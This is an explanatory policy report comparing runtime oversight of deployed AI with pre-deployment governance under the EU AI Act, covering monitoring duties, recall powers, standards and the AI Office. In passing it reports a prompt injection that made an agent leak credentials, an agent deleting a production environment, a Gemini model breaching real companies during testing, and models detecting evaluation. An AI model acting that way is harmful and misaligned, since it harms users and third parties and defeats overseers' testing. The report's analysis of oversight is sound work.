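# Runtime oversight of deployed AI systems compared with governance before deployment

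## What it means to oversee an AI system while it runs

Runtime oversight means observing, judging, stopping and correcting an AI system while it is operating. Pre-deployment governance, the more developed practice, consists of duties and tests that apply before a company releases a system or puts it to use. *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the think tank TRENDS Research, describes most regulatory frameworks as following a "checkpoint model", in which an assessor examines and approves the system, which is then presumed compliant until something goes visibly wrong. Pipeline governance, a related term, covers the rules for how a company builds, tests, documents and approves a system, rather than what the system does in use.

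Much of the argument concerns the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in listed sensitive uses, and general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models that underlie chatbots and many other products. Its *Article 3* defines the main roles. A provider develops a system or model and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. The market surveillance authority is the national regulator that can investigate a system and order it off the market, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. In practice the roles can overlap. A hospital that runs a diagnostic aid on another company's model is a deployer and partly an integrator, and TRENDS Research warns that each party in such a chain tends to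 blame another when something fails.

### One system from training to withdrawal

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications as a high-risk use. A provider might build such software on another company's general-purpose model and sell it to a large employer.

Rules can apply as early as training. The EU AI Act requires the provider to examine its data sets for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The company behind the underlying model must also notify the AI Office if it expects a model in training to cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026).

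Testing leads up to the conformity assessment, which determines whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Providers mostly carry out this assessment themselves, and outside assessors are involved only in limited circumstances. No regulator has to approve the product before sale. Providers also have considerable discretion in judging the result, because the technical standard on accuracy provides metrics and methods but no minimum score.

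EU law calls release "placing on the market" and defines it as the first time anyone makes the system available in the EU. The provider must register the system in an EU database before then. The maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must submit a safety report by the time its model is released.

Once the software is in use, the employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and suspend it if it appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 72* text requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime.

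It can be hard to tell when an update requires a fresh assessment under the Act. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The idea comes from product law. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) compares it with the EU's machinery rules, which test whether an unplanned change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. An inspector can usually judge this for a machine with a new part, but it is much harder to judge for software whose behaviour shifts without anyone having altered it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats such drift as the hardest case under the definition.

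The law provides two ways to remove a system, withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the provider only withdraws the application sorter, employers who already have it can keep using it to rank applicants.

### A duty, a power and a control

Oversight measures used after release differ greatly in what they can do, though people tend to call them all "monitoring". Suppose an update causes the application sorter to mark down people who took parental leave.

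Under Article 72, the provider must monitor the system after release. The provider may find the pattern when it next analyses its data, if the employer has passed on the relevant data. A yearly report to a regulator is also a duty that applies after release. It can reveal a fault, but somebody still has to act on it.

A recall order lets a regulator act after a system's release. Under the European Commission's *Article 79* text, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. The article does not specify how many days the evaluation may take. The authority also cannot begin the evaluation until it learns that there may be a problem, although the European Commission's *Market surveillance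 authorities under AI Act* page lists remote monitoring and access to source code among the authority's powers.

A runtime control works inside the running system or right beside it. For the application sorter, it might hold every rejection until a recruiter confirms it, or stop the ranking once rejections in one group pass a set limit. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a check that estimates, before each step, how likely the next action is to break a policy given the steps already taken.

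Lawmakers can require a company to build such a control, but that only creates a duty. For example, Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach the deployer in a form that lets a human overseer interrupt them, through a "stop" button or something similar. Yet Gardhouse and colleagues found that the Act does not oblige deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers specify, so an employer could buy the software with every safeguard designed in and leave some of them unused.

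The differences in speed are just as large. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. A 15-day correction period is more than 27 times as long as that outage.

### Four questions for every case

Whether anyone really oversees a running system comes down to four questions:

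1. Who can see what the system does?
2. Who decides that something is wrong?
3. Who can stop it, and how fast?
4. Who ensures that it is repaired?

Practitioners already have much the same concerns. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports what participants said. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?"

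Each party usually sees only part of a running system. The employer sees the rankings but not the model, and the model's developer may not know that anyone is using it for hiring unless a customer tells them. Activity logs would help, but they can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent. In Gradient Flow's 2025 AI Governance Survey, cited by TRENDS Research, fewer than half of organisations monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small companies, nine percent did.

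Deciding that something is wrong requires a standard, and some tasks barely have one. Gardhouse and Oueslati give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention, where no single output is correct. The Act does set a threshold for the worst outcomes, the "serious incident". This covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. But the duty to report depends on a causal link to the AI system, which may be hard to establish when a model, an outside tool and a customer's settings all contributed.

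The party closest to the system can generally stop it fastest. An employer can switch off a system that sorts job applications in minutes, whereas an authority has to evaluate the system and issue an order. Stopping also has technical limits. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic kill-switch works only if someone has specified in advance which events trigger it, and that rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state. Once an agent has sent a payment, for example, it has no such state to return to.

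Repair gets the least attention, and it involves more than patching software. Article 79 requires the company to correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, not just one customer's. Providers must also investigate serious incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific requirement for them to report the results. The Act gives the rejected applicants no right of their own to sue, so they would have to rely on other law.

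### Why the matter has sharpened

The first reason is AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent with access to a bank account or a production server can do damage directly, whereas a mistaken ranking of job applicants passes through a recruiter before it hurts anyone. An agent can also follow instructions from someone other than its user. In one incident that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe, an attacker hid instructions in a webpage, and an agent browsing the page for a user followed them and sent the user's login credentials to an outside server.

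An AI system's behaviour also changes with updates and surroundings, so test results can go out of date. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. An improved version, with a second agent acting as "CEO", did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system then lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were small, but an assessor who had seen only the good run at Anthropic would have passed the system. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) argues that if an agent's compliance varies with local institutional pressure, an evaluation at a single point in time is not enough where compliance matters. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect that they are being evaluated,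 so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour afterwards.

Developers run powerful models internally before releasing them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exception seemed less risky when a model in a laboratory could only answer questions. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model undergoing a cybersecurity test had got into three real companies' systems, using guessed credentials and details it had found on the internet. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Beyond testing, frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and their own staff may struggle to verify this oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety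 Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

### Three answers in dispute

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that present rules mainly govern AI systems before deployment. They accept that the Act applies to agents, and they describe regulators' powers in detail, including unannounced inspections and the reverse-engineering of product samples, but they object to when regulators receive information. The Act, they write, "largely relies on reporting that takes place prior to market placement", so a regulator may have a report that was accurate when filed but omits what the agent has done since. Providers must keep their risk assessments up to date, but periodic reports will generally satisfy that duty. The Act also classifies systems and models early, largely by a system's intended use or the computing power behind a model. An agent that later gains a new tool or permission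 can therefore become more dangerous without facing stricter obligations.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system throughout its lifetime. It is debatable whether this amounts to oversight, since each provider is watching its own product and the results may stay with the provider unless an authority asks for them or a serious incident must be reported.

The European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* calls the Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", though it describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*. In October, after a summer of agent incidents, she still praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with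 them, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page supports this reading, since it shows that the legislators had systems that continue to "learn" in mind when they required monitoring after release.

On this view, the gaps are in application and staffing. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement will also depend on member states designating their authorities and funding them properly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models had proposed 100 for the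 AI safety unit. Lower pay makes recruitment harder. Gardhouse and colleagues report pay of $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical posts at the AI Office, against $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Nobody can yet test this position on high-risk systems, because the duties for them begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. Some lawyers' readings suggest that the texts may prove quite strict. According to adamleonsmith's blog post summarising *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the paper holds that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot satisfy the Act's essential requirements today. Gardhouse and colleagues want more staff and expertise too, which narrows the disagreement to whether a well-staffed regulator, working from the present texts, would see what an agent is doing or would just receive better reports about it.

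Others give priority to control before release because some harms cannot be undone. Bengio and colleagues come closest to this position for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once the weights are out, the risks spread across borders, users can strip the safeguards off fairly easily, and no authority can recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues therefore want worst-case misuse tests before release and careful filtering of training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a broader position in September 2026, when he called for slower development so that safety research can catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea.

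Besides the release decision, Bengio and colleagues call for real-time monitoring of agents. They also made society's resilience to failures and misuse a separate research priority, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Control before release would also have to cover the developer's own testing, since the Gemini model broke into three companies during that testing.

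## EU rules for high-risk AI systems: certification before use and monitoring after it

Software that sorts job applications is a good test case for the EU's high-risk rules because almost all of the duties apply to it. Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses, covers AI for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A provider can avoid the high-risk label by showing that its system only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and a tool that ranks applicants on their work history almost certainly profiles them.

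Providers that judge their system to be outside the high-risk rules must still register it. The European Commission proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025, but Parliament and the Council kept it and only simplified the procedure, according to the law firm Cooley. Authorities will therefore have a list of these providers and can request the reasoning behind each entry.

The duties for high-risk AI systems have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for recruitment software and the other uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

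### Before the first sale

A provider preparing to sell the application sorter in 2028 would begin with risk management under Article 9. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how they could arise in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. For the sorter, a threshold might cap the difference in rejection rates between equally qualified men and women.

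The technical documentation records all this, along with the system's design, training data, oversight measures and plan for monitoring after sale. The provider keeps the file for ten years but does not send it to anyone when it is finished.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which providers of recruitment software carry out alone through a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the documentation shows compliance with the Act's requirements, and that the development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

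Outside assessors, which EU law calls notified bodies, have a limited role in certifying high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that, among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need one. Even providers of biometric systems may assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards the Commission has recognised for this purpose. AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment required by that product's own law. A medical device may need a notified body under that law, but not simply because it is classed as high-risk.

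The choice of assessor also affects what happens after the sale. A notified body that certifies a biometric system periodically audits the provider's quality management and must approve changes that could affect compliance. Its certificate lasts at most four years. The application sorter's self-assessment has no expiry date, and no outsider checks it unless an authority opens an investigation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, in digital form if it delivers the software digitally. It also registers the sorter in the EU database. The entry covers the sorter's purpose, its basic operating logic and whether it is still on the market, but not how well it performs for customers.

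### While the system is in use

Article 12 requires the sorter to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and employer monitor the sorter. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for recruitment, so the provider decides which events to record.

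Articles 19 and 26 require whoever controls the logs to keep them for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That is the provider if the sorter runs on the provider's servers, and the employer if it runs on the employer's. Six months is short for hiring, because an employer that recruits graduates once a year could lawfully delete one round's logs before anyone compares them with the next round's.

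Besides being able to stop the system, the people overseeing it under Article 14 must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, avoid trusting it too readily, and disregard or reverse its output. The provider either builds in the means to do this or specifies measures for the employer to carry out. Recruiters can easily stop using a ranking tool and read the applications themselves. Checking whether they are overseeing the tool is harder, because Article 14 does not require a record of how often they overrule the ranking. A recruiter who approves 300 rankings without reading them can therefore appear to comply.

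Under Article 26, an employer that suspends the sorter because it suspects a risk must also inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. This could alert them quickly, but only if the employer notices the problem. The Act's fundamental rights impact assessment might have prompted an employer to look for bias, but Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that it does not cover private employment systems.

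Applicants can also report problems. The employer must tell them it is using the system, they can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision that significantly affects them, and anyone can complain to the authority. However, a rejected applicant sees only their own result, so they can't see patterns across applicants.

The provider is better placed to find the pattern because it can compare customers. Article 72 requires it to use the performance data it collects to judge whether the system still complies. But the article, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, refers to data which "may be provided by deployers" and sets no interval for collecting or reviewing them. If customers run the sorter on their own machines, the provider will probably need a contract to get the data.

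Some patterns are also hard to see without sensitive information. Checking whether the sorter marks down disabled applicants, for example, may require processing data about disability. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers to process such data under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council specified that this permission does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

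Most of the resulting information stays with the companies:

| Record or duty | Who holds the information | When an authority sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | On request |
| Entry in the EU database (Article 49) | European Commission | At any time |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider or employer, depending on who controls them | On request |
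| Human oversight (Article 14) | Mainly the employer | On request or during an inspection |
| Employer's monitoring (Article 26) | Employer | On request, or unprompted if the employer suspects a risk or identifies a serious incident |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | On request, or unprompted if the provider finds a risk or must report a serious incident |

Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. An authority learns of other faults only after a company recognises them, an outsider complains or the authority's own inspectors investigate. The high-risk rules do not give authorities a continuous feed from the running system.

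### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk AI system must undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current customer will use the modified version. The definition of a substantial modification depends on whether the provider foresaw the change, so Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning after sale if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

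Planning changes in advance can work well. Suppose a provider plans to retrain its job-application sorter every month on recruiters' decisions. It could document which data it will use, which tests each new version must pass, and when it will return to the previous version. Updates within those limits would need no new assessment, and any that exceeded them would be easy to identify.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* applies the same logic to other kinds of change. An agent that picks from a documented catalogue of tools, or adapts to information in the current conversation, does not undergo a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented that behaviour. Updating a model's weights after deployment may count as one if the original assessment did not anticipate the update. The paper's hardest category is emergent drift, such as memories that shift from one session to the next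 or novel ways of using tools.

The rule has several weaknesses. A provider could describe its future changes so broadly that almost nothing would count as unforeseen, and for recruitment software no outsider reviews the description beforehand. Many small updates could also add up to a different system without any one of them seeming substantial. The recruitment software may also run on another company's model, which that company can update on its own schedule. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the software's provider needs, but it does not set a notice period for model updates.

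The employer can also trigger the rule. If it substantially modifies the sorter, for instance by retraining it for a purpose the provider never assessed, it legally becomes the provider, with the provider's duties. The original provider must then normally help. Under the Omnibus, this includes supplying the technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

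Changes in how applicants write can alter the rankings produced by a system that sorts job applications. *Who judges the judges* (Dussert, 2026) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues that covered 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations. Language models acting as evaluators favoured applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality, with a measured bias of 67 to 82 percent depending on the model. If many applicants switched to a new writing assistant, the rankings could shift. Because the system itself would not have been modified, only monitoring could reveal the shift.

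In its published answers on the AI Act, the European Commission explains that the evolution of a system has no legal implications in principle, but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate such developments in their risk management. This is sensible for changes people can predict, but it helps less with a change that the provider has neither predicted nor detected.

### What an authority can demand and order

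Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing, including remote access through a technical interface where appropriate. To get source code, an authority must also show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and that tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

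The Omnibus changed Article 77 so that bodies protecting fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating the sorter, send their requests for documentation kept under the Act to the market surveillance authority rather than to the company. The authority obtains the documentation from the company if necessary. It must respond without undue delay, but has no fixed deadline. These bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

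Under Article 79, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the sorter within 15 working days, or set a shorter deadline. The EU's general product rules normally require the authority to give the company at least ten working days to be heard before it issues the order. In an ordinary case, five weeks could therefore pass between the end of the evaluation and the required correction. The authority can skip the hearing if the case is urgent.

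If the company does not act in time, the authority can ban or restrict the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in other member states must restrict the product too. If there is an objection, the Commission has six months to decide. The national measure can stay in place meanwhile, so the long periods mainly affect how soon people in other countries are protected.

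Under Article 82, an authority that finds a system lawful but still dangerous can require the company to remove the risk. The provider of the application sorter, for example, might have followed every procedure and still missed that the system penalises applicants for parental leave.

If one company or corporate group develops both the sorter and the general-purpose model behind it, the Omnibus makes the AI Office exclusively responsible for supervising the provider. An employer outside the group remains under its national authority. A national regulator that suspects the provider of an infringement must send a reasoned request to the AI Office. Even if the regulator has good evidence, the AI Office can take up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, though it can act sooner and can also open a case on its own initiative.

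### Later dates and a looser monitoring plan

The Omnibus postponed the duties for recruitment software by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12. The legislators said that the standards and the member states' preparations were late. They also kept an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of the sorter before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for systems sold to private employers.

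This is fairly lenient toward older software. A sorter that is regularly improved will probably come under the rules soon after the start date, but one whose design doesn't change could stay outside them for years, even if its results get worse as the job market changes.

There is some disagreement over whether the post-market monitoring rules already apply. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, apparently because the Omnibus defers only the first three sections of Chapter III and both articles are in Chapter IX. This reading is hard to defend in practice, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the deferred part, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions. A provider selling today would therefore have little reason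 to think that Article 72 applies to it.

The final text weakened the requirement for a monitoring plan. The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding act by 2 February 2026, with a template and a list of elements that every plan had to include. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this harmonised plan to give businesses more flexibility. Under the final text, every provider still needs a plan as part of its technical documentation, but the Commission must publish guidance with a template instead of adopting a binding act. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment software. In the recitals, which explain the law, the European Parliament and Council describe the template as voluntary.

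The legislators argue that this lets a provider fit its monitoring to its own organisation. A hospital scanner and an application sorter do need different data. But ten providers of application sorters could now each measure bias differently, and an authority would struggle to tell from their files which product was performing worst.

The Omnibus moved AI in machines out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's provisions on logs, human oversight, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The list of provisions omits Article 26, so it does not require the machinery rules to repeat the deployer's duty to monitor the system and suspend its use.

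### The unfinished standards

The Act's requirements are general, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into criteria an engineer can check. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing most of these standards.

One harmonised standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard that helps providers show compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act, and declares that it "changes everything". The standard deals with how a company organises, documents and maintains its work, so it is mostly pipeline governance.

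The standards that apply more directly to running systems are still in preparation. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out as a draft for comment in May. Its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment the same month and is planned for publication on 12 January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the first part of the "trustworthiness framework" as under development. That part will cover logging, transparency and human oversight, so it may do more than any other document to determine what Articles 12 and 14 mean in practice.

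In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up delayed standards by letting them skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), so the first published text could still contain a weakness that someone had pointed out. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

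The delay affects providers differently. A biometric provider without a harmonised standard to follow must go to a notified body. The maker of the application sorter can assess its own system with or without standards, and without them it has even more room to decide what is good enough.

The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are late too. They were due by 2 February 2026, but a draft appeared only in May. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on the duties themselves will follow.

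### Whether the rules fit agents

If the provider turns the sorter into an agent that still ranks applicants but also interviews them by chat, books meetings through recruiters' calendars and sends the rejection emails, it legally remains a high-risk recruitment system. The Arthur Cox law firm reads the Commission's draft guidelines as extending high-risk classification to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. On that reading, the provider could not avoid the classification by splitting the work among several agents.

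Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act's requirements suit a more stable product than an AI agent. Their clearest example is the data rules, which assume a finite data set that a provider can examine before release, whereas an agent continually takes in new information and carries it from one setting to another. The sorter's provider can check its training data for bias in advance, but not what the agent will remember from next year's interviews. They also find the robustness requirement too narrow because it focuses on technical backups and does little to address objectives that shift gradually or failures that appear only after long use.

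One objection to Article 14 of the EU AI Act is that it treats oversight mainly as human attention. A recruiter can stop an AI agent, but the agent may already have sent 500 rejections. Useful control would depend on tools such as automated logging and anomaly detection.

The EU AI Act covers systems that change after deployment as well as stable products. Its definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy" and possible "adaptiveness after deployment". Article 9 calls for continuous risk management throughout a system's life, and Article 72 requires monitoring for just as long, including, where relevant, of interactions with other AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* regards the lack of a separate legal category for agents as a deliberate choice that saves legislators from rewriting the law whenever the technology changes.

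That paper also shows how the general wording can lead to strict requirements. It argues that the provider should withhold an agent's ability to delete files rather than instruct it not to delete them, because an instruction is not a security control. An agent that summarises email, for example, should be able to read messages but not send or delete them. If an action cannot be undone and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the agent needs approval or some other external constraint before it acts, because checking afterwards is not enough. On this reading, Article 14 would require the recruitment agent to pause before sending rejections if the provider's own risk assessment found the danger too great.

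The critics have a weak case if they mean that the Act's duties stop at release, but a better one about specific requirements. The accuracy and data requirements fit open-ended tasks poorly, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* concedes that the draft standards only partly address the problems it identifies. When the paper appeared in April 2026, the working draft on cybersecurity did not reflect recent surveys of attacks on agents, which had come too late. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that defines which technologies a notified body may assess. Recruitment agents do not need a notified body, so the provision will not lead to expert review of them.

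The paper concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot satisfy the Act today. This may be hard to enforce, because the provider first judges through a self-assessment whether drift is traceable. A careful provider would keep replayable records and compare the agent's behaviour with the version it assessed, as the paper recommends. But a provider that has built no way to detect drift might find none and declare that its agent complies.

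Dussert uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system remains compliant because it once passed an assessment, but acknowledges that the Act requires continuous monitoring. Dussert built an open-source tool, GOVLLM, to help with that monitoring. Several small language models act as judges, scoring each of a system's answers against criteria such as transparency and data protection. The tool combines the scores using weights set by the operator, and stops sending work to any model that falls below the minimum on any criterion. If the judges disagree too much, a person is meant to decide.

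In the trial, the four judge models agreed with the reference answers on 49 annotated examples between 51.5 and 69.1 percent of the time, which is low for a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Changing the order of the questions cut agreement by up to 25 percentage points. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and larger ones might do much better, so the trial is not evidence against continuous monitoring in general. Still, the results mean that a provider could install this kind of compliance monitor, log a score for every answer its agent gives and have only weak evidence that the agent treats applicants lawfully.

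## EU rules for general-purpose AI models: the AI Office's powers and their first use

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and one supervisor for their providers, the AI Office, because a fault in one model can affect many products. The model behind software that sorts job applications, for example, may also run thousands of other products. If that model readily helps with cyberattacks, the makers of those products can add filters, but only the company that trained the model can retrain it. Without a single supervisor, national authorities would also have to deal with the same fault separately in each product.

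Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, defines this as risk that comes from a model's most powerful capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that depend on it.

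The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can add other models, and its published answers on general-purpose models list tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools as possible grounds. This partly meets the objection that an agent can gain new tools without facing stricter duties, though officials would have to notice the change and designate the underlying model.

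### What Article 55 and the Code of Practice require

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release and use. They must track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. Security matters because a thief who copied a model could run it without any safeguards.

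Because Article 55 covers risks from use, its duties continue after release. But it contains no equivalent of Article 72, which sets the monitoring duty for high-risk systems. The detailed commitment to monitor models comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote at the Commission's request.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its safety commitments as a cycle. For each systemic risk, the provider gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For example, a provider might find before release that its model can discover flaws in other companies' software, and add a filter that refuses requests to exploit them. If it learns after release that users get round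 the filter by splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps, under the Code it should revise its estimate of the risk and reconsider whether the filter is enough.

The provider largely chooses how to monitor. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods including user feedback, bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. A bug bounty catches only problems that outsiders find and report, whereas analysing inputs and outputs could reveal an attack that nobody outside the company has noticed. The AI Office learns the results mainly from the provider's safety report, which the provider must update at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

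The Code is stricter about outside testing than the high-risk rules. The maker of the application sorter can assess its own product, but a company that signs the Code must use independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

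The AI Office would currently struggle to dispute a company's claim that it could not find a qualified evaluator. In June 2026, nearly a year after the Code appeared, the office was still asking experts what qualifications evaluators should have and how independent they should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. Article 55 still binds companies that do not sign, and they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that they can also expect more requests for information.

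### From a question to a recall

The AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It had held such dialogues for a year before it could compel anyone to answer.

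Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission may formally request a provider's documentation, or any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies, even if it does not suspect a breach. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement, can also ask the Commission to send such a request.

The Commission sets the deadline for each request, and the Act gives no minimum or maximum. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company ignores the request, the Commission can send another, after which the company risks a fine. An unwilling provider could therefore gain some time with little consequence.

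The Commission can also test the model itself. *Article 92* allows this if the information already gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. For a systemic-risk investigation, the Commission does not have to complete an exchange of documents first, so it could act soon after an alert. It must still consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Its request for access must include a deadline, but the evaluation has no time limit.

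Finding testers could take longer than getting access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure and took effect on 10 August, provides for an open call to recruit outside experts. The European Commission must consider whether a candidate has had contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel as testers, so the panel is probably the quickest source.

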